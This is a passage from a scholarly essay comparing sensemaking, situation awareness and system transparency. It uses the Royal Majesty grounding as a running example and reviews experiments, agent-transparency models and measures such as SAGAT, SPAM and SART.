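The process begins with *E*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*I*) and ℋₜ = *r*ₜ(*E*ₜ). If *s*(*E*ₜ, *H*\*ₜ) ≥ δ, the decision maker accepts *H*\*ₜ and stops. If every score is below δ, the decision maker extracts more evidence, retrieves more hypotheses, or does both at the next step. Extracting more evidence gives *E*ₜ₊₁ = *E*ₜ ∪ *f*ₜ₊₁(*I*), where ∪ means that the two sets are combined. Retrieving more hypotheses gives ℋₜ₊₁ = ℋₜ ∪ *r*ₜ₊₁(*E*ₜ), or ℋₜ ∪ *r*ₜ₊₁(*E*ₜ₊₁) if the new evidence is used. This repeats until the score of some hypothesis reaches δ.

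Some invented numbers show how this would work on the ship. Suppose δ is 0.7, and the evidence at 19:20 consists of coordinates on the track, a stable map and an echo at the right moment. The hypothesis "we are on the track" might score 0.95, so the officers accept it and stop looking. About an hour later, the lookouts report red lights. If the second officer counts the lights as evidence, the score might fall to 0.6, and he would have to gather more evidence or think of another hypothesis, such as "we have drifted west". But if he never extracts the lights as evidence, or gives them almost no weight, the score stays above 0.7 and the officers continue to accept the original hypothesis.

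The notation can therefore show where the reasoning failed. An officer can miss a sign (*f*), fail to think of the right explanation (*r*), or weigh the evidence badly (*s*), and each failure would need a different remedy. A false hypothesis can also survive if it scores well, because the rule calls for new hypotheses only when none of the current ones is good enough.

However, the formal version leaves out the theory's most distinctive claim, that the information a person extracts depends on the hypothesis they currently hold. Its extraction function takes only raw information as input, whereas Klein and his colleagues claim that the general saw more tanks because of what he already believed. A more faithful version would write the function as *f*ₜ(*I*, *H*\*ₜ₋₁), with the last accepted hypothesis as a second input. The rules also allow the two sets only to grow, although people often discard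 evidence. Zheng and colleagues meant the scheme as a basis for decision support, and they built it into a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer that lets a doctor correct the AI's evidence, hypotheses and weights. They had not yet tested it with dermatologists when they published it.

### Experiments

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from experts' accounts of difficult cases. The Army team used many such cases to build and revise the theory, so those cases cannot also serve as an independent test of it. The team also ran some experiments, whose participants came mostly from information operations, the military specialty concerned with influencing what people in a conflict zone believe and decide.

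In the first experiment, eleven specialists read a series of situation reports from a peacekeeping mission in Bosnia and described what they thought was going on. Two raters classified each statement. They could not reliably distinguish all six moves, so they used three. Elaborating accounted for more than 60 percent of the sensemaking statements, questioning for about a third, and comparing for 5 percent or less. Experts and novices hardly differed. The raters also had a category for remarks about anomalies but put none in it. This fits poorly with a theory in which anomalies usually start the process. However, the raters worked from summaries, and people may leave out anomalies they have already explained.

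A second experiment, with 60 people, tested how experience affects the way people question a frame. Twenty were members of the public, 23 had almost finished their training in information operations, and 17 had worked in the field. They read about a real problem in Kosovo. After American troops withdrew the armoured vehicles escorting a bus that took Serb students to college, the number of riders fell from at least 60 a day to 10. The Americans assumed that the students had chosen to stop riding, but their mothers had stopped them from going.

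Five of the 17 people with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. The same numbers asked whether somebody else was making the decision. Experienced people were therefore about four times as likely to question the frame, but most of them did not. The better questions did not lead to better answers within the exercise. Only three people in the whole study thought of the family, and experience made no difference. However, participants could not get their questions answered, whereas an officer who asked on a real mission could have found out.

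The same people also read about an Afghan governor who had met with America's adversaries, and had to work out what he was doing. Half of the public and 47 percent of the field group considered that he might be friendly to the United States, but only 17 percent of the trainees did. Training may have given the trainees a ready-made frame but not the experience to doubt it, though this is a guess.

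These results complicate one piece of advice that Klein's followers draw from the theory. According to Commoncog, people who try to keep an open mind do worse than experts, who commit early to a specific explanation and notice their errors sooner because they know what to expect. The essay adds that a single expert who succeeded by keeping an open mind would refute the theory. In the governor exercise, 59 percent of the field group said people should suspend judgement until they knew more, about twice the figure for the public. These officers might not suspend judgement on a real mission, however, and the two raters initially agreed on only 56 percent of the cases. The experienced officers were also more confident on average, which fits the advice better. Sieck and colleagues rightly call their own evidence on this point mixed.

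The theory also implies that people will work better with frames they built themselves than with frames a machine gives them. Alotaibi and Baber, in *Mixed Initiative Sensemaking With Automation*, tested this with a card-sorting task. Volunteers had to work out which group would attack which institution, where and when, by sorting pieces of information into categories, which were sometimes their own and sometimes supplied to them. They were more consistent with their own categories, even though the supplied ones were perhaps more practical. They also did not always group information the way the computer did.

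The result fits the theory, but consistent judgements can still be wrong, as those of the Royal Majesty's officers were. Another finding from the same experiment may matter more to operators. When the computer displayed its confidence level as a score or a colour, people tended to accept that level and base their decisions on it, even when doing so was not rational. So people may resist the way a machine organises evidence but still accept the confidence level it displays for the conclusion.

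Few researchers outside Klein's circle have tested the theory. Pontis and Blandford, in *Understanding "Influence"*, noted that it was one of the dominant models of sensemaking but that nobody had tested it extensively on different kinds of task. They asked eleven researchers to work out how a scientific community was structured, a very different task from those on a ship's bridge.

A more basic weakness is that the theory can describe almost any behaviour after the event. If an officer reacts to a missing buoy, he is questioning his frame, and if he dismisses it, he is preserving his frame. To predict which he will do, researchers would need to know how much contrary evidence breaks a frame, and under what conditions. Sieck and colleagues acknowledged that they still had to specify more precisely how each move works.

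### The dispute between Endsley and Klein

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley treats sensemaking as the slow, deliberate part of reaching situation awareness. An experienced operator usually recognises a situation at once, and has to build an explanation only when recognition fails. On this view, sensemaking is one route to comprehension, the second level of her model, so the model already has room for it. Klein replied the same year with a commentary, "Whose Fallacies?". Wickens, in the same journal, agreed with Endsley about the fallacies she had identified in her critics' work.

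Much of this dispute is about terminology. In a 1995 passage quoted in Human Factors 101, Endsley, like Pew, distinguished awareness from the process of reaching it. The Army team's statement that sensemaking is "a process, not a state" is compatible with that distinction. Roth and colleagues accordingly treat sensemaking as the process and situation awareness as its product. In their framework, sensemaking feeds two loops by producing expectations, which direct attention and perception, and goals, which drive planning and communication.

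The argument over whether sensemaking is deliberate is also partly about definitions. The 2007 chapter defines sensemaking as "the deliberate effort to understand events", so Endsley can fairly say that it leaves out the instant recognition that makes up much of an expert's work. But the theory's claim about frames is broader than this definition. When the chief officer saw the echo, his frame led him to recognise a buoy without deliberate effort, which suggests that frames shape quick recognition as well as slower reasoning.

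Lundberg (2015), in *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, shows that whether Endsley's model looks like a one-way sequence or a loop depends heavily on how one draws the diagram. Critics sometimes call the model a one-way sequence and contrast it with sensemaking, which they describe as a loop. But when Lundberg rearranged the core of the model in a circle, it closely resembled the perceptual cycle, an older psychological model in which expectations direct exploration and what people find changes their expectations.

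Lundberg combines the two approaches. He describes awareness as having four parts: the objects a person has noticed, the frame that defines what kind of situation this is, the implications of the objects within that frame, and a horizon of plans and expected events. He illustrates this with an air traffic controller in a Swedish simulator who wore eye-tracking glasses. When an aircraft approached, the controller looked only at its radar label, the wind display and the runway, in that order, and cleared it to land before he had finished checking the runway. He knew where to look from the frame "this aircraft is coming in to land", and the implication of the empty runway was that the aircraft could land. Lundberg chose the episode because it was a clear illustration, so it does not show that controllers generally work this way.

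His main criticism of Endsley is that "comprehension" covers both the frame and its implications. The second officer had the implications right, since if the ship was on its track, a missing echo probably did mean that the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. But the frame, that the ship was on its track, was wrong, and a comprehension test that did not separate the frame from its implications might miss the error.

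In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber point out that Klein's term "frame" can mean either a general belief, such as "a stable map is an accurate map", or a belief about the case at hand, such as "we are within 200 metres of the track". Calling the first a mental model and the second a situation model separates two kinds of belief that need different corrections. Better training could have changed the first, while a look at the Loran-C set could have changed the second. Attfield and colleagues also think that people usually apply several frames at once, and that sensemaking is often spread across a group and its equipment. It was spread this way on the Royal Majesty, where the lookouts saw the lights and the master noticed that a buoy was overdue, but nobody connected the two observations.

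Better definitions will not settle some of the disagreement, because it is about how people think, including whether they carry complete mental models in long-term memory. In Endsley's model, experts use stored mental models to recognise patterns. The Army team considers a comprehensive model of a complex, open system unrealistic. In its view, even experts have only fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect, which they assemble into a model when they need one. The Royal Majesty accident seems to support this view. The officers knew what DR meant and knew from experience that the satellite signal sometimes failed, but they never put these pieces together into the right explanation. However, one accident cannot show how experts' knowledge is normally organised.

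The two sides also differ on whether an analyst can say in advance what an operator ought to perceive. Endsley lists the elements that matter in each job. If facts become data only within a frame, such a list depends on one, and may leave out whatever would matter if that frame were wrong. That premise is too strong if it means that people notice only what they can explain. The lookouts reported the lights without knowing what they meant, and the nurse noticed the limp arm before she suspected an infection. A weaker claim, that a frame makes some facts much easier to notice than others, is close to what Endsley says about expectations and goals.

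The most important disagreement is about what makes people change their minds. If the officers' main problem was that they did not notice the letters DR, larger letters and a louder alarm should have helped. If Klein is right that people need a competing explanation before contrary evidence can have much effect, the officers might have noticed a larger DR and explained it away, as they did the missing buoy. Researchers could test this in a ship simulator by letting crews drift off course while the screen shows a false position. Some crews would get a more conspicuous warning, while others would get the original small one but would be asked by the instructor at the start of the watch where else the ship might be if the receiver were wrong.

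## Transparency as a property of the system

Larger letters and a louder alarm would change the ship's equipment, not its officers. Research on transparency starts with the equipment, partly because designers control it. A manufacturer can enlarge a warning on every receiver it sells, but it cannot control how an officer interprets a missing buoy.

There are good reasons to treat transparency as a property of the system. Even diligent operators cannot use information that the equipment never presents. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty received positions from both the GPS and the Loran-C set, but the NTSB found that it used only one at a time and could not show the officers the two together. Anyone can inspect a display before an accident, whereas investigators have to infer what an officer was aware of. Because a crew shares a display, a single flaw in it can mislead all of them.

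The case is stronger for software that keeps changing. Training gives operators a mental model of their equipment, and for an ordinary radar that model may stay correct for years. In the conference slides *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) points out that developers may update a learning system every month, week or even day, so training people once is not enough. The National Academies also expect operators' mental models of such systems to become outdated, and want the display to compensate.

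### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

The word "transparency" has several meanings, and two of them are nearly opposites. In computing, it often describes software that works without the user noticing it, so that the user can attend to the task. Most human factors researchers use it to mean that the operator can see how the machine works. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, treat transparency as a design principle for making an autonomous agent's inner workings visible, so that people can judge the reasoning behind its actions. The word can also mean public disclosure, as when a company publishes details of the data behind a model. The National Academies mention several broader meanings, such as organisational and data transparency, but concentrate on what a person needs while overseeing a running system.

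The radar screen on the bridge of the Royal Majesty was transparent in the sense that an officer could look at it much as he would look at the sea. It showed a map of the track and buoys on top of the radar picture. Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* explains that only the map relied on the failed GPS receiver for its position. The screen therefore combined a false picture with a true one, and an officer had no reason to wonder where each part came from.

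For the other sense, the National Academies adopt the definition "the understandability and predictability of the system". According to *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of research on robots, one of the most common definitions is similarly that people can observe and predict how the system behaves. Both definitions describe the system by what a person can do with it. Transparency is therefore a property of a system in roughly the way that legibility is a property of handwriting, which also depends on the reader's eyesight and knowledge of the language.

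### The three levels of agent transparency

The best-known model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an operator should be able to learn from the display of an "agent", meaning a robot or a piece of software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The model uses Endsley's three levels and draws on John Lee's proposal that a system should show its purpose, process and performance in a simple form that does not overwhelm the operator.

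**Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. One prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles draws possible routes on a map as dashed lines, which become solid when the operator confirms the plan.

**Level 2** covers the agent's reasons, including the constraints it considered. In one design, the size of each vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle could reach a target, and the opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can see from the icon that it lacks the right equipment.

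**Level 3** covers what the agent predicts, including the chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction. A map might show the vehicle's projected path with a margin on either side that widens where the agent has less confidence that it can follow the path.

The boundaries between levels are not always clear. Chen and colleagues assign a grid of coloured blocks to level 2. The grid shows how much fuel a new plan would use and whether it would take the reserve below a red line. This information helps to explain the agent's choice, but it is also a forecast. The levels are more useful for sorting an operator's questions than for sorting screens.

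The transparency levels also work differently from Endsley's levels, despite the shared numbers. In her model each level builds on the ones below, whereas a screen can show a prediction without giving any reason for it. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. A level of display can also affect more than the matching level of awareness. In one later experiment, people understood a robot's reasons better when the display also showed the robot's predictions.

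Transparency is meant to produce calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is. A transparent display should make operators less likely to accept bad advice or override good advice, so it should reduce trust in an unreliable system. Chen and colleagues also consider an operator who rightly overrides the agent but then makes the wrong correction, so even calibrated trust does not guarantee a good outcome.

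Four years later, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) revised the model. It now described the levels as independent, but added loops to show how the agent's goals, reasoning and predictions affect one another. For example, if a vehicle predicts that it will reach a signpost but gets stuck in mud, it needs a new goal, which brings new constraints and predictions. The operator has to be able to follow these changes as they happen.

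The revision also made transparency two-way. One of its examples is a robot mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its display shows the robot's surroundings, resources and goal, the main reason for its current action, such as saving time, and its expected arrival. It also shows the robot's estimate of what the soldiers are doing, so they can notice when it is wrong. The next step would be to let people correct the robot, for example by telling it to ignore a constraint that no longer matters, but the researchers had not yet added such controls. Two-way transparency also depends on what the operator tells the machine, so it is not a property of the display alone.

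### Two other ways to decide what to show

The idea that a robot should show what it understands about the people around it came partly from Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force. In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) thought researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, as explanations of odd behaviour or figures for reliability. He listed six things, which he called models, that people should be able to learn.

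Four models are about the robot and its work. The *intentional* model covers why the robot exists and how it will treat people, including whether it might ever override an order. The *task* model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. A search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time is working properly if it is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is wrong if it is supposed to be flying back to base. The *analytical* model covers how the robot makes decisions. An operator who knows that the robot relies on ground sensors can take over when someone has tampered with them. The *environment* model covers the robot's information about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

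The other two models concern the human side. The *teamwork* model shows who is responsible for which task and how much the robot may do alone, and the *human state* model shows whether the robot has detected that its partner is overloaded, upset or tired.

Lyons's list is broader than the Army model, and much of it does not need to be on a screen. He expected training to supply most of the intentional and analytical models. An officer on the Royal Majesty would have benefited from knowing how the autopilot's alarm could miss a false position, and he could have learned that once, ashore. But he needed a display to show him that the receiver had lost its satellites at 13:12. Lyons puts both kinds of information under one heading, which makes his list more complete but makes it harder to distinguish the system from the operator's mental model of it.

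Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, start instead from the decisions an operator has to make. They work out what the operator needs to know about the AI to make them, and sort those needs by Endsley's levels. Level 1 explanations answer "what" questions about the system's inputs, outputs and actions. Level 2 explanations answer "why" questions. Level 3 explanations cover what the system will do next, what it would do if circumstances changed, and what would have to change to produce a different result.

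Their framework differs from the Army model in several ways. It moves the agent's goals from level 1 to level 2, because a goal helps to explain an action. It adds "what if" questions to level 3 and covers systems that make no plans, such as image classifiers. Because it starts from each person's job, two people watching the same machine may need different displays.

Sanneman and Shah illustrate this with a rover searching another planet for water, supervised by an engineer and a scientist. To test whether the engineer has the right information about the battery, they would freeze a simulation and ask the engineer how much charge is left (level 1), how much the rover needs to reach its next stop (level 2), and whether it can get there and still do its scientific work (level 3). A skilled engineer might work out the third answer from the other two, but often the calculation is too hard or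 there is too little time, and the system should then give the answer directly. The second question is not really a "why" question, so here too the levels are applied more loosely than they are defined.

A designer who started by listing the states of the Royal Majesty's receiver would have included dead reckoning, which the receiver did display. Starting with the watch officer would have meant asking what he needed to keep the ship off the shoals, including how far the displayed position might be from the true one. Degani estimates that this error grew by about half a nautical mile an hour. The receiver could not have calculated the exact error without satellites, but it could have prominently displayed how long it had been estimating the position. I think SAFE-AI therefore has the better method for choosing what to show, although the result still has to be a property of the equipment.

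### What to show now and what to explain later

Sanneman and Shah use "explanation" for almost any information an AI system gives a person about itself. The National Academies use timing to distinguish display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives an operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability is the ability to give the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually afterwards. Endsley drew the same distinction in slides, and added that explanations are separate from a system's outputs while transparency is built into the operator's interface.

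The National Academies expect that when events move fast, operators will depend on the display for the decision at hand, and explanations will mostly help with later decisions by correcting their mental models. When there is time to think, as when a planner reviews a recommended course of action before approving it, an explanation can affect the decision directly.

The letters DR were an attempt at display transparency. Months earlier, after one of the episodes of "chopping" that led the crew to trust the autopilot's alarm, someone could have explained to them why it would not always sound. The same explanation would have been of little use at 22:10 on 10 June, when there was white water ahead.

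Early AI programs could explain a conclusion by listing the chain of rules behind it, but such a list can be longer than anyone wants to read, and many newer systems have no such rules to list. The National Academies also cite studies in which explanations led people to rely too much on a system, even when the explanations told them nothing new.

Christopher Miller, whose view the National Academies present alongside their own, doubts that real-time displays can help operators understand an AI system in demanding military work. He argues that operators will be too busy to evaluate what the system is doing, so they will have to come to understand it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. This is persuasive for a pilot under fire, but much less so for a ship's officer on a calm watch. It also depends on the length of the message, since a busy person can read a mode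 indicator but not a chain of reasons. And the officers could not have learned from any briefing that a cable would come loose an hour out of port.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A system can show people what it is doing and still mislead them about how sure they should be. The National Academies use a scheme by Endsley and Debra Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty.

- *Data uncertainty* comes from missing, old, noisy or conflicting data, or from sensors that may not be reliable. The receiver's loss of its satellites belongs here.
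- *Comprehension uncertainty* comes from the way a system combines and classifies data. A program that labelled radar echoes might be unsure whether one was the BA buoy or the AR buoy.
- *Projection uncertainty* concerns what will happen next, such as how far the wind will push a ship in the coming hour.
- *Decision uncertainty* is about whether a chosen action will have the desired result. Holding the same course might or might not bring the ship safely to Boston.

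The Army model places uncertainty at level 3, with predictions. That is too late for the Royal Majesty, where the data were uncertain from the start, which made every later judgement uncertain too. The robot mule's display goes further than the model suggests by putting a halo around some of the icons for the robot's surroundings to mark them as uncertain.

Uncertainty is also hard to show well. Chen and colleagues point out that raising the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like a small improvement, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities. They also advise showing military planners the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss. This framing may lead to better decisions, but it is chosen partly for its effect on the operator's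 choice, which is a different aim from letting the operator see into the system.

### The three ideas compared

| | Situation awareness | Sensemaking | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing it is | A person's state of knowledge | A process of building and revising an explanation | A property of the system, seen mainly in its display |
| When it operates | At every moment of the task | Mostly when something does not fit, until an explanation seems good enough | Whenever the system is running, whether or not anyone is looking |
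| What failure looks like | The officers do not know that the ship is miles off its track | An officer blames the radar for a missing buoy | The receiver changes mode, and its display looks almost the same |

A system can lack transparency for years without causing harm. The receiver's display was just as poor on earlier voyages, but this mattered little while the satellite signal held. Designers therefore cannot infer that equipment is transparent from the fact that crews are coping well.

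### Information on view and information understood

The receiver showed its mode with two codes, SOL and DR, which the officers understood. In Degani's reconstruction, the master and the chief officer compared the receiver's coordinates with the pencil mark on the chart on the second afternoon and were satisfied.

A second device on the bridge recorded the fault. The bell log, a machine against the rear wall, automatically recorded the ship's course and speed from the GPS. After the GPS signal was permanently lost, it recorded courses of 197° and 000° in turn, and a speed of 12.7 knots every time. The ship was actually steering about 336° and, for much of the voyage, travelling at around 19 knots. Nobody seems to have compared these figures with the compass.

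According to the NTSB, the crew noticed SOL and DR immediately after the ship ran aground. They now had a reason to doubt the receiver, although the letters were no larger than before and the officers had learned nothing new about what they meant. This is good evidence that people can have information displayed in front of them without understanding it, and it fits Klein's claim that a frame determines what people treat as data.

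Defenders of transparency can reply that this display was never transparent. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, describes the two codes as squeezed in between the digits for latitude and longitude. The screen was also away from the officer's usual post. The receiver could switch on an external alarm when it lost its satellites, but nobody had connected one. According to the NTSB, the codes were the primary sign of trouble and the autopilot's alarm only a backup, but the crew treated the alarm as the primary one. Under the National Academies' definition, a transparent system has to be understandable, so printing a code somewhere on it is not enough.

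The reply is right about this receiver, but its reasoning could become circular. If a display counts as transparent only when its operators understand it, then every misunderstanding proves that the display was not transparent, and a lack of transparency cannot explain the misunderstanding. Researchers need a standard they can apply before an accident, such as whether a trained officer at his usual post, with no reason to suspect a fault, can tell the mode at a glance. The receiver would fail that test. The crew's discovery after the grounding does not count in its favour, because by then they were looking for a fault.

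A transparent display can show only what the system has registered. The autopilot never registered the GPS receiver's warning, so a perfect display of its state, reasons and predictions would still have shown a ship on course, with little uncertainty. In a letter of recommendations after the accident, the NTSB concluded that the autopilot could have detected the error near Nantucket if its makers had enabled it to compare the GPS with the Loran-C. The Loran-C set was mounted above the chart table, beside the GPS receiver that the officers were copying from.

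## Whether situation awareness can be measured or is a label given after accidents

Situation awareness, like transparency, can be criticized as circular. The American psychologist John Flach made this criticism in 1995 by asking two questions. He asked how we know that an operator lost situation awareness, and the answer was that the operator did the wrong thing. He also asked why the operator did the wrong thing, and the answer was that the operator lost situation awareness. Each answer relies on the other, so together they establish only that something went wrong.

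Flach accepted "situation awareness" as a name for a group of problems worth studying, but he objected to treating it as a cause. In a 2015 commentary on Endsley's model, he traced the disagreement to an older one about mind and matter. If the mind and the situation are separate systems, awareness is a picture in the head that an investigator can compare with the facts. If the mind is a means of adapting to what situations demand, the two form a single system, and a pilot's beliefs explain little without a description of what the cockpit showed and what the flight required.

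### Folk models and "lost" awareness

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended the criticism to other popular terms in the field. They use "folk model" to mean an everyday explanation that researchers treat as a scientific one. Such a model replaces one broad label with another instead of breaking the first into measurable parts. No observation could prove it false, and people soon apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

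Dekker and Hollnagel's main example is complacency. When a crew misses a fault in the automation, investigators may say that the crew was complacent, which means little more than that the crew did not check enough. The same criticism applies to "overreliance on automation", the NTSB's first probable cause for the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The term is also easily applied to different situations. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues used "automation-induced complacency" in the title of their 1993 paper on an experiment in which volunteers missed engine faults while busy with other tasks, but a simplified flight simulation is very different from a ship's bridge on the second day of a voyage. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to spend less effort inferring states of mind and more describing how people perform.

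Dekker added a moral argument in 2015. Researchers sometimes defend a term like situation awareness by saying it means only what their test measures. He called this an ethical cop-out, because investigators and courts take the term to mean something real and accuse people of losing it. His examples include a British coroner's 2010 verdict on deaths from friendly fire and the NTSB's report on Comair flight 5191.

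The Comair pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, before dawn on 27 August 2006. The runway was too short for their aircraft, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The NTSB listed irrelevant conversation during taxiing as a contributing factor and wrote that it had resulted in a loss of positional awareness. Loss of positional awareness here means that the pilots did not know which runway they were on, which was already clear from the aircraft's location. It does not explain why the runway looked right to them. The first officer remarked that it was odd to see no lights, but he had noticed lights out around the airport on an earlier night, which gave him an explanation. The NTSB's finding was still more than a label, because it identified the conversation as a cause of the loss.

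Researchers also compile these labels into statistics. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps in which Hartel, Smith and Prince found that a lack of situation awareness was the leading cause. Reviewers of past accidents cannot test what the crews knew, so they have to judge it from the records, knowing how each flight ended. The circular reasoning Flach described is hardest to avoid in such reviews.

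In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three, and argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, that they are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be proved false. The distinction from performance matters most here, because the circularity Flach described arises only if poor performance is the sole evidence of poor awareness. Adams, Tenney and Pew had made the same distinction in 1995. A pilot can know exactly what is happening and still fly badly because of poor coordination, while a pilot using autopilot can perform well with very little awareness.

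Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) continue their wider argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, though they do not discuss situation awareness by name. They argue that the field has treated people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s and has tried to remove the variability in how they work. In their view, systems run only because people vary what they do to make up for what designers failed to imagine. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff with new patient-monitoring equipment went through a long routine of assigning channels and labels to build a display they could use. They came to call it the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it before every operation.

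This criticism concerns what a test of awareness should contain, not whether such a test works. Experimenters who used the manufacturer's original screen would have been testing staff on a display that nobody worked with. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking workers directly about the obstacles they face, including the "stupidest thing" that managers ask them to do. Researchers could start the same way when they write awareness questions.

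### SAGAT and a worked example

The reply by Parasuraman and his colleagues depends on whether researchers can measure awareness before anything has gone wrong. The best-known attempt is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. Researchers analyse the job to find out what an operator needs to know, and write questions about it at all three levels of awareness. While an operator works in a simulator, they freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the displays and ask some of the questions before resuming the simulation. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, or with the answers of experts who have full information.

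Here is an invented freeze on a simulated ship that has drifted off its track, like the Royal Majesty.

| Question | Level | Officer's answer | Correct answer | Margin allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the ship's heading? | 1 | 335° | 336° | 5° | 1 |
| What is its speed? | 1 | 14 knots | 14.3 knots | 1 knot | 1 |
| How many ships are within 6 miles? | 1 | 2 | 2 | None | 1 |
| How is the GPS receiver finding the position? | 1 | By satellite | By dead reckoning | None | 0 |
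| How far is the ship from its track? | 2 | 0.1 miles | 15 miles | 0.5 miles | 0 |
| Which nearby ship has to give way? | 2 | The one to port | The one to port | None | 1 |
| How deep will the water be in 30 minutes? | 3 | 40 metres | 9 metres | 5 metres | 0 |
| Will the ship to port pass ahead or astern? | 3 | Astern | Astern | None | 1 |

The officer scores 3 out of 4 at level 1, 1 out of 2 at level 2 and 1 out of 2 at level 3. The total is 5 out of 8, or 62.5 percent, which seems tolerable even though the officer is about to run the ship aground. All three wrong answers come from one false belief about the receiver. A colleague who got only those three questions right would score 37.5 percent but would probably prevent the grounding.

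Researchers therefore learn more from the score on each question than from the total. Suppose twelve officers use the old receiver and twelve use a redesigned one, with four freezes each. That gives 48 answers to each question for each receiver. If 12 of the 48 answers about the receiver's mode are right with the old display (25 percent) and 36 with the new one (75 percent), the designers know what they have improved, which they could not learn from a change in the total alone.

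*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) examined how often these measures detect a difference that researchers expected, for example between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT did so in 85.5 percent of 152 studies. Some of these studies departed from the recommended procedure by merging all the questions into one score, freezing the simulation only once or twice, or asking questions only at the end. In the 64 studies that followed the procedure, the figure was 94 percent.

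The test has several weaknesses. Researchers have to think of the right questions, and few people would have thought to ask about the receiver's mode before the Royal Majesty ran aground. An officer who has just been asked about it will also probably look at the receiver when the screens come back on. Researchers can only partly hide the important questions by mixing them with many others. The test also can't be used on a real ship, because it requires freezing the action.

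Another worry is that a test with blank screens measures memory rather than situation awareness. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker point out that people who understand a situation better tend to have a simpler mental picture of it. An expert might therefore forget details that a novice is still tracking. Endsley found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory, which answers the simplest version of this worry. But experts might still lose marks for details they were right to ignore if the questions don't fit the job well.

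There is less evidence that the test gives consistent results. Cronbach's alpha measures how well the items in a test agree with one another, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. In a study of nursing students that Priambodo and colleagues reviewed in 2022, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. A low figure matters less for SAGAT than for a personality test, though, because an officer can know the traffic perfectly and still be wrong about the ship's position.

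### Questions during the task, and ratings after it

Francis Durso and his colleagues designed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) for air traffic controllers, who often know where to find a fact without memorising it. The simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. The researchers signal that a question is waiting, and the controller accepts it when ready. They then ask it and record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. They treat the delay before accepting as a sign of workload and the time taken to answer as a sign of awareness.

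The two tests can give different results for the same person. If researchers asked the officer in the example how the receiver was finding its position, he would get it wrong under SAGAT. Under SPAM, he could walk to the chart table, read the letters DR and answer correctly after ten seconds, and the question itself might have prevented the grounding. So SPAM is the better test of whether people can find information when prompted, and SAGAT is the better test of what they know without a prompt. The Royal Majesty's officers could have checked the mode at any time, but nothing prompted them to look.

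Endsley concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well, but that SPAM detects expected differences less often than SAGAT. SPAM detected them in 64 percent of studies, and other questions asked in real time detected them in 73 percent. SPAM made performance worse or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any. SPAM scores also sometimes vary with workload, partly because people can put off a question until they are less busy.

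Endsley was comparing her own method with a rival. The 94 percent for SAGAT covers only the studies that used it as she recommends, so 85.5 percent may be the fairer figure to compare with SPAM's 64 percent. The difference is still large, but both figures may be too high, because a study could count as a success even if only one of its several results was significant.

Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, operators finish a task and then rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands on their attention (how unstable, variable and complex the situation was). Four concern the attention they could supply, such as their concentration and spare capacity. The last three concern their understanding, meaning how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation seemed. The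 ratings in each group are added up and combined into one score:

Awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The result can range from −14 to 46. Suppose the officer in the example has had a quiet watch. He rates demand at 6 in total, supply at 19 and understanding at 18, which gives 18 − (6 − 19) = 31. A second officer has seen red lights that should not be there and has begun to doubt the GPS. She rates demand at 15, supply at 20 and understanding at 9, which gives 9 − (15 − 20) = 14. The officer with the false belief therefore scores 17 points higher on SART than the one who is starting to correct it.

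The numbers are invented, but Endsley found the same problem in real studies in a separate 2020 meta-analysis. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and tested knowledge, but most found no significant relation. SART scores did correlate with people's confidence and workload. In one study, people who gave themselves higher SART ratings were more confident in their answers but less accurate. People may also rate their awareness highly because the task went well, which would make the measure circular in the way Flach described. SART can show whether operators feel in control, which designers may want to know, but it is a poor test of whether operators understand the situation correctly.

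This weakens part of the 2008 reply, in which Parasuraman and his colleagues listed people's own ratings among the ways to measure awareness. Of the three methods, these ratings are the hardest to defend as a measure of it.

### Whether prediction breaks the circle

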